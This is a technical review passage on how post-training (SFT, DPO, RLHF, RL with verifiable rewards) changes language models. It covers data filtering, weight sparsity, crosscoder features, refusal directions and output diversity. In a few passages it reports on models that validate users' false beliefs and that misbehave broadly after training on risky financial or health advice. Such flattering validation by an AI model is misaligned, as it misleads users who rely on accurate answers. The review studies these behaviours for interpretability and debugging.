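Substitution seems to be common in SFT data. Google DeepMind's deletion of the prompts that mentioned dates barely reduced Gemini's confusion about the year. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found that removing examples also did little to reduce most of the habits they studied in Olmo 3. They fine-tuned the pre-SFT 7-billion-parameter model on about 25,000 of its SFT examples. They then ranked the examples with methods including EK-FAC, probes and a language-model judge, and removed the top 10% or 25%. For most habits, such as using bold text, presenting both sides and telling users that their feelings are valid, this worked no better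 than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples paired "valid" with a word like "feeling" or "concern", yet the model kept using the phrase after they removed 10% of the data. Deleting every bold marker from the training text didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text either.

The judge and probe rankings did work in a test where half of 12,000 examples gave risky financial advice, which makes a model misbehave more widely. Removing the judge's top 6,000 examples cut the misbehaviour from 18.7% to zero, and using the probe's ranking cut it to 2.7%. EK-FAC's ranking cut it only to 12.2%, close to the 13.9% from random removal. Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the other habits were already in the model as part of an assistant persona, and that almost any SFT data brings the persona out. Training on coding problems alone produced most of these habits. Their runs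 were small and updated only a set of added weights, so full-scale SFT could have different effects.

Refusal was the exception. Filtering out the top-ranked examples reduced it. Training on coding problems did not produce it, but adding those examples back to the coding data did. This last test shows that the examples were enough to restore refusal in that setting, which removing them could not establish. The OLMo 2 regression was also a change in refusal, so the effect of filtering on it may not be typical.

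Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless reduced bold text and other formatting during DPO by leaving the relevant tokens out of training, although targeting one kind of formatting often reduced the others too. Their result is compatible with Rosser and Lee's because Bhalla and colleagues were undoing what DPO had added to an SFT model, while Rosser and Lee were trying to remove habits that appear almost as soon as a model starts to act as an assistant.

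## Locating the change inside the network

RLHF changes a model's behaviour by changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If those changes had a recognisable form, a researcher could compare two checkpoints and see what RLHF contributed, without knowing the reward or the training data. Researchers have looked for such a form in the weights, in the activations they produce, and in features extracted from the activations. Differences are easy to find at every level, but it is much harder to show that a particular difference causes a behaviour, or that it came from RLHF rather than from the data or the training settings.

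### How many weights change

The simplest comparison is to count the weights that stay the same. If a model has n weights and c of them differ between the two checkpoints, the update has a sparsity of 1 − c/n.

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) calculated the share of weights that training left unchanged in public checkpoints, treating two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. After what they call reinforcement learning, 68.5% to 96% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% after SFT. The weights that did change were in nearly every layer. In Tülu 3, DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter model and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter model.

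Their reinforcement learning category includes models trained with DPO and similar methods. The models in it that did go through reinforcement learning were trained on mathematics or other reasoning, so none is a clear example of RLHF in the narrow sense.

The training method also turned out to matter less than the responses. The next table gives the share of weights that stayed the same:

| Method | Responses close to the model's own | Unfamiliar responses |
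|---|---|---|
| SFT | 91.2% and 69.4% (two models) | 6.8% |
| DPO | 81.4% | About 7% |

The table shows that SFT can produce sparse updates and DPO dense ones, so a sparse update is not a reliable sign of reinforcement learning. The SFT models in the first column had trained on correct answers they generated themselves. The table doesn't prove that familiar responses cause the sparsity, because the models it compares have different developers and settings.

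### Changes hidden by rounding

Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a number format that keeps two to three significant digits. Rounding to this format hides any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes. If each training step moves it by 0.000003, that takes about 26 steps in the same direction.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured weight updates during reinforcement learning on maths problems. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% were unchanged after rounding. The training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, so small changes accumulate and some eventually become large enough to change the rounded values.

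Repeating the training at higher precision tests the rounding explanation directly. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) did this with float32, a much finer number format. The models performed identically, but the sparsity disappeared.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, also found a fault in the original count. Near 0.001, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.000008 apart, so a tolerance of 0.00001 counts a weight as unchanged even if it has moved to the next value. When they compared the stored values exactly, 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. Of two models trained on mathematics from Qwen3-14B, the one trained with reinforcement learning kept 68.3% of its weights unchanged, and the one trained with SFT kept 18.8%.

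The difference between the methods thus remains with a better count, but rounding can't fully explain it, since SFT checkpoints are rounded too. Learning rate probably explains part of the rest. Miahi and Belilovsky call it the main factor controlling sparsity and note that reinforcement learning typically uses lower rates than SFT because higher ones make it unstable. When Zhu and colleagues raised the rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. Running SFT at the lower rate used for reinforcement learning would show how much of the difference remains.

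Sparsity also depends on the length of training. Using the fixed tolerance of 0.00001, *Sparsity Curse* (2026) again finds fewer changed weights after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards than after SFT, but the share of changed weights grows as training continues. Two developers could therefore report different sparsity for the same method just because one trained for longer.

### Whether the changed weights are special

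Even if rounding hides most of the changes, the visible ones might show where in the network the new behaviour resides. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one set of attention weights, on average 58% of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, against 43% expected by chance. When the researchers rotated the weight matrices without changing the model's outputs, this extra overlap disappeared. They conclude that the pretrained model's structure steers the updates to particular places.

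Rounding could also produce some of this overlap. Small weights need the least movement to change visibly after rounding, and all five runs began with the same small weights, but the chance figure assumes that every weight in the matrix is equally likely to change. Rotation doesn't settle whether rounding contributes, because it also changes which weights are small.

Mukherjee and colleagues identified the weights that had changed during training, went back to the starting checkpoint, and repeated the training with all other weights frozen. The new model did at least as well on their benchmarks as the model from the first run, and with DPO, 94% of the two models' weights matched. That figure overstates the agreement because it includes the frozen weights, which match by construction. If the frozen weights made up 81.4% of the model, as in the released Tülu 3, only about two-thirds of the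 trained weights ended up at the same values.

Training a random selection of weights may work as well as training a chosen set. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained a randomly chosen 1% of the weights in small Qwen2.5 models, using verifiable rewards. This nearly always matched or beat full training. They tried 20 selections that had almost no weights in common. The learning rate was 100 times higher than in full training, and the runs collapsed more often. Still, if nearly any 1% works, good performance from training a chosen set is not evidence that the set was special.

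The size of the weight change is also a poor guide to what happens to behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a predictor of how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. On a small image-classification problem, the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% for the total change in the weights. In language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71%. Models sometimes forgot nothing after a large weight change and a lot after a small one.

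### Shared and model-specific features

Activations are closer to behaviour than weights are, because they show what the network computes for a particular text. But a single activation usually helps represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is designed to separate these concepts into features, each with a direction in activation space and a strength that varies with the text.

A crosscoder extends the idea to two models. It works as follows:

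1. Both models read the same text, and the researcher records their activations at the same layer, $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$.
2. An encoder turns the two sets of activations into a single list of feature strengths $f_j$, most of them zero.
3. Two decoders use that list to rebuild the activations of each model,

$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}+b^{\text{chat}}.$$

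4. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping few features active.

Each feature therefore has one strength but two vectors, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$. If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base vector should shrink to zero. The usual measure compares the lengths of the vectors:

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|-\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right).$$

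A value of 0 means that only the base model uses the feature, 1 means that only the chat model does, and 0.5 means that the vectors are equally long. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) counts features above 0.9 as chat-only and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared.

### Features that only looked new

Earlier researchers had suggested that chat-only features were concepts introduced by fine-tuning. When Minder and colleagues examined the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, they found that most of the apparent chat-only features were artefacts of how the crosscoder was trained. The standard method keeps few features active by adding a penalty,

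$$\sum_j f_j\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big).$$

One artefact arises when a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. Shortening the base model's vector for it reduces the penalty but increases reconstruction error. The reduction can outweigh the increase, and the vector then goes to zero even though the base model represents the concept.

The other arises because the penalty is the same whether or not the models share a feature. Suppose a concept has strength 3 and a vector of length 1 in each model. A shared feature adds 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 to the penalty. A chat-only feature and a separate base-only feature add 3 + 3 = 6, so the penalty doesn't push the crosscoder towards the correct description. The team found pairs of chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

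To detect both problems, they took each chat-only feature and asked how well it could explain the base model's activations. They found the multiplier that fits best,

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\|^2,$$

and divided it by the corresponding multiplier for the chat model. A ratio near 0 suggests that the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 that it is equally present in both. By repeating the calculation separately on the reconstructed activations and on the reconstruction error, they could tell which artefact was responsible.

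To correct this, they changed the training method to BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text and drops the rest, with no penalty on vector length. It produced fewer chat-only features, but most of them passed the test. One responds when a user states something false, and would presumably respond to the Great Wall claim. Others respond to harmful requests or to questions about the model's own feelings.

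About 40% of these features were active mainly on the chat template's special markers. A base model has seen few of those markers, so some chat-only features may reflect familiarity with the format as much as new behaviour. The method also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has started to respond to different text.

Comparing a base model with a chat model doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF either. To isolate it, one would train the crosscoder on the checkpoints just before and just after the RLHF stage, which several open model families would allow for DPO. Bhalla and colleagues come closer by comparing features before and after DPO, though they use one sparse autoencoder for both checkpoints.

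### Toxicity after DPO

A model's behaviour can change without the network gaining any new feature. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium, a small base model from 2019, less toxic, then traced how the network had changed. DPO was the only training between the two versions, so it must account for the whole difference.

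Their analysis concerns the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token position at a time. An MLP block computes

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i \sigma(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i,$$

where x is the incoming activation, σ is a fixed function, and each of the 4,096 terms has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The key determines how strongly the term responds to x, and the value is what the term then adds. To find terms that promote toxic language, the team trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from GPT-2's activations and looked for value vectors pointing in the same direction. Several of these promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting just one from the final activations lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

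DPO lowered the score further, to 0.208, but hardly changed the toxic vectors. The activations reaching them shifted, so the vectors' keys responded less. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to this shift. Most terms in an MLP block are inactive at any moment, and in GPT-2 an inactive term still has a slightly negative coefficient. If the coefficient is −0.1 and the value vector moves by −0.01 in some direction, the output moves by +0.001 in that direction, so ten thousand such changes would move it by 10.

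Lee and colleagues enlarged seven of the toxic key vectors to confirm that the model could still produce toxic text, and its toxicity score rose to 0.458. So DPO had bypassed this ability without removing it. But enlarging those keys would probably make any version of GPT-2 more toxic, so the experiment doesn't prove that avoiding them accounts for all of DPO's effect.

The training data also made a simple mechanism more likely. The toxic examples were GPT-2's own text, steered towards toxicity with the same classifier that the team used to find the toxic vectors. Pairs of responses judged by people would differ in many ways besides toxicity, and the mechanism might be less simple.

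Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is why DPO made small changes everywhere. Mukherjee and colleagues later found that removing the penalty from a reinforcement learning run hardly affected the share of weights that stayed the same (68.8% without it, 69.8% with it). This is weak evidence against the suggestion, because the number of changed weights doesn't measure the size of the changes.

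### Refusal under different training methods

The toxicity experiment had no SFT arm, so it can't show whether the bypass is specific to preference training. In 2026 another team compared training methods on refusal of harmful requests. They fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B on 20,000 matched examples in three ways: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that included a stronger model's reasoning, and ORPO. ORPO is a preference method that combines the SFT loss with a term comparing the preferred response with a rejected one.

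For each trained model, the researchers calculated a refusal direction, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. In all three families, the directions after SFT and ORPO were much closer to each other than to the direction after SFT with reasoning. Adding reasoning to the answers therefore changed the models' representation of refusal more than adding preferences did. This isn't very surprising, since ORPO includes the SFT loss on the preferred answers, whereas adding reasoning gives the model different text to learn.

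The parts of the network that influenced refusal depended on the model as well as the method:

| Model | After SFT | After ORPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mainly attention heads | Spread over MLP blocks |
| Gemma 2 9B | Spread fairly evenly | Spread fairly evenly |
| Qwen3 8B | Mainly MLP blocks | Mainly MLP blocks |

Preference training seems to have moved the computation in Llama but not in the other two models, so the three share no pattern that would identify preference training. The refusal directions were mostly stable when the researchers resampled the test prompts, but this doesn't measure how much the directions would vary between training runs.

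The team left out PPO and GRPO because these methods train a model on responses it writes itself, so it can't learn from the same data as the others. The results therefore apply to one preference method, not to RLHF. To study RLHF, one could compare the model's internals with those of a best-of-N control arm.

### Testing whether a difference matters

If RLHF makes a model's answers both longer and more agreeable, a feature that represents long answers will differ between the checkpoints, possibly more than any other feature. But changing that feature might not affect how agreeable the answers are.

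A researcher can test a feature by copying it from one model to the other and measuring the behaviour again. For example, RLHF might raise agreement with false claims from 20% to 30%. If copying the RLHF model's feature into the earlier model raises its rate to 27%, the feature reproduces 70% of the effect. The reverse test copies the earlier model's version of the feature into the RLHF model. If agreement falls only from 30% to 28%, the feature is mostly dispensable, because something else can produce the behaviour without it. Changing a random feature by the same amount is a useful control, since any large disturbance can alter a model's answers.

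Minder and colleagues did a version of this with Gemma. They added a set S of chat features to the base model's activations,

$$h_S=h^{\text{base}}+\sum_{j\in S}f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}},$$

passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ and compared the top half with the bottom half. Near the start of a response, the top half closed 50% of the gap between the models and the bottom half 6%. For the standard crosscoder, Δ didn't pick out the more important half, as one would expect if many of its chat-only features were artefacts.

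Using all the features closed 78% of the gap near the start of responses but only 59% over whole responses, so the crosscoder missed much of the difference between the two models. Using the chat model's activations on the template markers and the base model's everywhere else did about as well as using the best half of the features. KL divergence also covers every difference in the models' predictions, including format and tone, so it doesn't measure whether a feature makes the model agree with false claims.

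OpenAI's researchers have tested features against a specific behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't. They ranked its features in two ways. The first was by how much their activation differed from that in a better-behaved model. The second was attribution, which estimates how much a feature contributed to a given response:

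$$-(g\cdot d)\,\big((a-\bar a)\cdot d\big).$$

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the activation, $\bar a$ is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on the response. The score is high if the feature is unusually active and makes the response more probable. The researchers calculated the score for 148 pairs of responses, one undesirable and one appropriate response to the same prompt, and took the difference within each pair.

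They then strengthened or weakened the top 100 features from each ranking and had a language model grade the new responses. More of the features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. The features that differ most between two models therefore do not necessarily have the largest effect on behaviour.

The feature with the highest attribution represented provocative, extreme writing, and strengthening it increased undesirable validation by 40%. It was also the top feature for a different model, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and which misbehaved more widely as a result. A feature that can cause several kinds of bad behaviour may not be the one that training changed to produce a particular kind. To attribute the behaviour to RLHF, a researcher would have to change the feature only by the amount it changed between the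 SFT and RLHF checkpoints, then measure how much of the behaviour results.

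## Output diversity and generalisation to new inputs

Researchers have used several of these methods to test two common claims about RLHF: that it makes a model's answers more alike, and that it helps the model handle prompts unlike those in its training data. Controlled experiments give both claims some support. But SFT can also make answers more alike, and most recent work on generalisation uses verifiable rewards instead of human preferences.

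### Measuring diversity

If a model writes about a lighthouse keeper every time someone asks for a short story, it lacks diversity within a prompt. If it answers every question in the same style, it lacks diversity across prompts. For a measure D that scores a set of responses, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, define

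$$D_{\text{within}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}D\big(\{y_{i1},\dots,y_{iK}\}\big),\qquad D_{\text{across}}=D\big(\{y_{11},y_{21},\dots,y_{N1}\}\big),$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the j-th response to prompt i. They used 500 prompts with 16 responses each, sampled at temperature 1. There are several common choices of D:

| Measure | How it works | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| EAD | Counts distinct sequences of one to five tokens, relative to the number expected from random draws | Varied wording |
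| Sentence-BERT | Subtracts the average similarity of the responses' embeddings from 1 | Varied content |
| NLI | Uses a classifier to find sentences that imply or contradict each other | Conflicting claims |
| Vendi score | Turns the embedding similarities into an effective number of different responses | Many distinct responses |

If eight of 16 responses are copies of one text and the other eight are copies of an unrelated text, the Vendi score is 2.

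Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over exact outputs, not how much those outputs differ in content. Suppose a model always writes one of two equally likely 200-token stories, and a single early word, "queen" or "fisherman", decides which. Its average entropy per token is (ln 2)/200, or about 0.003, although the two stories have little in common. Another model might tell one plot in a thousand equally likely wordings. Its entropy over whole responses is 6.9, ten times the first model's, although the plot is always the same.

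Something like the second case occurs in practice. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the diversity of stories by Olmo 3 Think and its base model. Post-training raised the score for wording from 0.23 to 0.80 and lowered the score for content from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who only counted repeated phrases would have concluded that the stories had become more diverse.

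Even the content score doesn't show which viewpoints have disappeared. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* approaches this by having models simulate many different people, either by raising the temperature or by describing each person.

Less diversity is not always worse, since a factual question may have only one good answer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) counts a model as collapsed only if its outputs vary less than the texts it is meant to match. Some models are too diverse by this standard, because their outputs vary more than those texts.

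### SFT, best-of-N and RLHF on the same task

Kirk and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known controlled comparison. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries to produce an SFT model, fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries, and trained the SFT model further with PPO at β = 0.05. As a third condition, they used the same reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model. For instruction following, they took existing SFT and RLHF models from AlpacaFarm, a public research framework.

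Within a prompt, RLHF made LLaMA's summaries much less diverse in wording and content than SFT did, while the NLI score hardly differed. The LLaMA scores appear only in charts, but the paper gives figures for OPT, an older family of models that the team trained at five sizes. These are the results for the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters:

| Diversity score | SFT | RLHF | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
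| Within a prompt, wording | 0.79 | 0.07 | Not given |
| Within a prompt, content | 0.45 | 0.06 | Not given |
| Within a prompt, NLI | 0.06 | −1.54 | Not given |
| Across prompts, wording | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Across prompts, content | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Across prompts, NLI | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

A content score of 0.06 means the RLHF model wrote almost the same summary of a post every time. Across prompts, its summaries were as varied as the SFT model's.

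Kirk and colleagues describe their across-prompt result as the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF biases a model towards one kind of text whatever the prompt. The evidence for this is weaker than for repetition among responses to the same prompt. Diversity across prompts dropped only slightly in LLaMA, and in OPT the gap in content scores was 0.10 for the smallest model and zero for the largest.

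Initial tests on the instruction-following models found no meaningful difference in diversity. Kirk and colleagues suspect their measures were inadequate, because they suit short texts and RLHF models write longer answers. The SFT baseline may also have already lacked diversity, because its examples came from text-davinci-003, an RLHF model.

### How well the models generalised

To test generalisation, the team gave the models unfamiliar inputs and had GPT-4 compare each output with a reference answer. The generalisation gap is the win rate on familiar inputs minus the win rate on unfamiliar ones. A poor model can have a small gap. For example, a model whose win rate falls from 10% to 5% has a smaller gap than one whose win rate falls from 60% to 50%.

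The summarisers were trained on Reddit posts and tested on both Reddit posts and news articles. RLHF beat SFT on both, and best-of-16 beat RLHF on both. The difference between performance on Reddit posts and on news articles was about the same for all three methods, so RLHF's advantage over SFT changed little on the new material.

In instruction following, the gaps were also similar on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions from various public sources. In a direct comparison, though, RLHF's win rate against SFT was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the familiar instructions. RLHF had a clear advantage only on the hardest test, where each request contained several linked steps, so the claim that RLHF generalises better under distribution shift depends heavily on that test.

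The result also depends on GPT-4 as the judge. The team had people rate summaries of 25 news articles from each model, with two ratings per summary. GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the reference summaries 24% of the time, and the SFT model's 8% of the time. People preferred each model's summaries to the references 30% of the time. This sample is much too small to overturn the main result, but the human ratings don't support RLHF's advantage on news.

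### What best-of-16 isolates

In the LLaMA experiment, the best-of-16 summaries were at least as varied across prompts as the SFT model's, in both wording and content. The reward model's preferences alone were therefore not enough to cause RLHF's small loss of diversity across prompts, so something in the training must have contributed. Best-of-16 also had the highest win rate, so better summaries didn't require that loss of diversity.

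The main comparison of diversity within prompts leaves out best-of-16, so it can't show how much of the far larger loss there came from the reward model. Best-of-16 also limits selection, since it can make a response at most 16 times more probable. Stronger selection with the same reward might have reduced diversity too.

The reward model generalised well. It matched human choices on 75.8% of the Reddit comparisons and 71.6% of the news comparisons, where people also agreed with each other less. Kirk and colleagues infer that best-of-16 did worse on news because the SFT model wrote worse candidates, not because the reward model selected poorly among them. In instruction following, RLHF beat best-of-16, so training can improve outputs in ways that selection doesn't. They did not investigate why the ranking of the two methods changed between tasks, and the tasks used different training procedures.

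### The objective as a cause

The ideal solution of the KL-penalised objective offers one explanation for lost diversity. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one scores 0.5 higher, then at β = 0.05 the ideal policy makes it $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the ideal policy gives every response some probability as long as the reference model does, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. This is true only in the narrow sense that the lower-scoring response keeps a nonzero probability. In this example that probability is about 0.005%, so few users would ever see the response.

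When two responses score equally, the ideal solution also leaves a 90-to-10 split between them unchanged. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) analyses a simplified problem with a fixed set of options and finds that training with a KL penalty can't end with more diversity than it began with. Without the penalty, standard algorithms including GRPO always collapse in that setting. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes collapse to maximising average reward.

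Rewards can also increase diversity. If a model gives one of two possible responses a 10% probability, and that response scores 2.2 points higher than the other, ideal training at β = 1 makes the two equally likely.

An older argument concerns the direction of the KL divergence. Pretraining minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(H\|M)$, where H is the distribution of human text and M is the model's distribution. This divergence is large if the model gives little probability to things people write. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that RLHF resembles minimising $D_{\text{KL}}(M\|H)$, if human approval stands for probability under H. This reverse divergence is large if the model writes things that people wouldn't, but a model can keep it fairly low by producing only one common kind of answer. But both divergences are zero when M equals H, so the direction matters only if the model can't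 match the target or training stops early.

Kirk and colleagues repeated RLHF with the penalty coefficient β set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. A larger β should restore most of the SFT model's variety, but the summaries became less diverse within prompts and generally worse. At β = 1, a score gap of 1 should multiply the odds by only 2.7, so PPO probably fell well short of its target. The objective may still explain much of the collapse at small β, but it doesn't explain this result. The result also isn't universal, since a tenfold increase in the penalty preserved some variety in *Echo Chamber*.

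### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a different cause, which they call typicality bias. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarises it, people who compare responses systematically prefer familiar text to unusual text. The consequences are easy to derive. Suppose the reward is a quality score q plus a bonus for text that the reference model finds probable:

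$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

Substituting this into the ideal solution gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{\,q(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, training cubes the reference probabilities and then rescales them to sum to 1. Three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% end up at 78%, 17% and 5%. A slight preference for familiar text among raters can therefore make the model strongly favour one answer, even when raters see no difference in quality.

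The same researchers propose a remedy called verbalized sampling. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the jokes are more varied than five separate requests would produce, the model can evidently still write them. But this isn't evidence that raters caused the repetition, because the method might recover the missing jokes just as well if SFT or the algorithm had caused it.

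Stating the probabilities may not matter much either. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for many answers on simple questions that have many possible answers. With up to 100 answers per question, Llama 8B covered 92.4% of the possibilities after the plain request and 93.8% with verbalized sampling. For GPT-4o, the figures were 92.8% and 87.2%. Most of the benefit seems to come from asking for a list, perhaps because a model is less likely to repeat an answer already in its context.

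A better test of typicality bias would check whether raters choose the more probable of two responses when both are equally good, then train on comparisons with that preference removed. Juzek and Ward ran a loosely similar experiment on chatbot vocabulary, but the result was inconclusive. Human taste also can't be the direct cause of narrowing in Olmo 3, because its preference pairs involved no human raters. The models that wrote or judged the responses may still have learned that taste from people.

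### Losses at each stage of Olmo 3

Stages other than reward-based training may also reduce diversity. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), O'Mahony and colleagues measured diversity after every step of a controlled pipeline. SFT and reward-based training had different effects on the diversity of token predictions and of whole outputs. Measuring only one of these could therefore lead researchers to attribute a loss of diversity to the wrong stage.

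Karouzos and colleagues give the most detailed recent breakdown. They tested 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, sampling 16 responses to each prompt at temperature 0.6. The Think and Instruct pipelines both go from SFT to DPO to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, while the RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives changes in the content score as percentages of the base model's score:

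| Pipeline | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (average) | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Both full pipelines lose the most diversity at SFT. In Karouzos and colleagues' own averages, Instruct lost 38 points at SFT and 23 at DPO, which doesn't fit their description of it as collapsing at DPO.

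Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint, which had kept only 38% of the base model's diversity, and raised that to 62%. SFT can therefore restore diversity as well as remove it. This agrees with the finding in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that fine-tuning can move a model towards its target whether the model starts with too little or too much diversity.

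Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of teacher models. Two models wrote the Think examples, while the Instruct examples came from a wider mixture. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two datasets also differ in their prompts and in whether the answers include reasoning. A cleaner test would collect answers to the same prompts from two teachers and from ten, then fine-tune a copy of the base model on each set.

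The effect of DPO depended on how much diversity remained after SFT. DPO removed 37% of the remaining diversity in Instruct and about 11% in Think. According to Karouzos and colleagues, DPO has little to change in a model that has already collapsed, because the preferred and rejected responses are about equally typical under that model. That explanation needs more support, since other models wrote the responses in Olmo's pairs and the two pipelines used different preference data.

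Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes. To separate the two, the team recalculated diversity using only correct answers on six tasks with automatic checks:

| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Instructions with exact constraints | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

On HumanEval, the models lost diversity mostly because they stopped writing faulty programs. Stories can't be checked for correctness in the same way, but their quality improved as their diversity fell. Think and Instruct had an effective number of about 2.6 different stories per prompt, compared with 6.9 for the base model, and a language-model judge preferred their stories more than 97% of the time.

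RL-Zero's 93% is weaker evidence than it seems that reinforcement learning is harmless to diversity, because these models also improved much less. The judge preferred their stories to the base model's only half the time, as expected given that none of their rewards were for stories. On school mathematics they answered 50% to 61% of questions correctly, compared with 93% for Think. Comparing models of equal accuracy would be more informative. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and Think with reasoning switched off both scored about 49%, and the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse. However, switching off reasoning puts Think in an unfamiliar situation.

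That same intervention restored diversity on almost none of the tasks, so writing out the reasoning isn't what makes Think's final answers alike. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that inference-time methods alone can't solve the problem, but they didn't test asking for a list of answers, which works well in other models.

### Memorising, generalising and forgetting

Recent studies of generalisation mostly compare SFT with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. The best known is *SFT memorizes, RL generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025). According to *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026), it found that reinforcement learning can generalise beyond its training examples in controlled tasks where SFT tends to memorise. One reason to expect this difference is that SFT trains a model to reproduce particular solutions, while outcome-based training rewards any route to the right answer. SFT was still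 useful for teaching the output format and initial behaviour.

The main objection is that reinforcement learning may only make existing abilities more reliable. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has probability p of solving a question on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose one model solves each question half the time, while another always solves 60% of the questions and never solves the rest. With one attempt per question, the first scores 50% on average and the second 60%. With 32 attempts, the first solves almost all the questions at least once, while the second still solves 60%. Similarly, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models often caught up with their reinforcement-learning versions when both had many attempts.

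Qu argues that both accounts can be right, depending on what the base model can already do. In experiments, some small models could perform every step of a task but never produced a complete solution during training, so reinforcement learning had nothing to reward and failed. After a modest amount of supervised training on combining the steps, reinforcement learning produced large gains.

Forgetting is a separate question from generalisation. Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting tracks the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs. They argue that online reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it trains on responses the model already writes with some frequency, so the model can learn a new task with little change to its output distribution. SFT on someone else's answers may require a much larger change. If this is right, the source of the responses matters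 more than the reward, and SFT on the model's own correct answers should also cause relatively little forgetting.

### Reinforcement learning before pretraining ends

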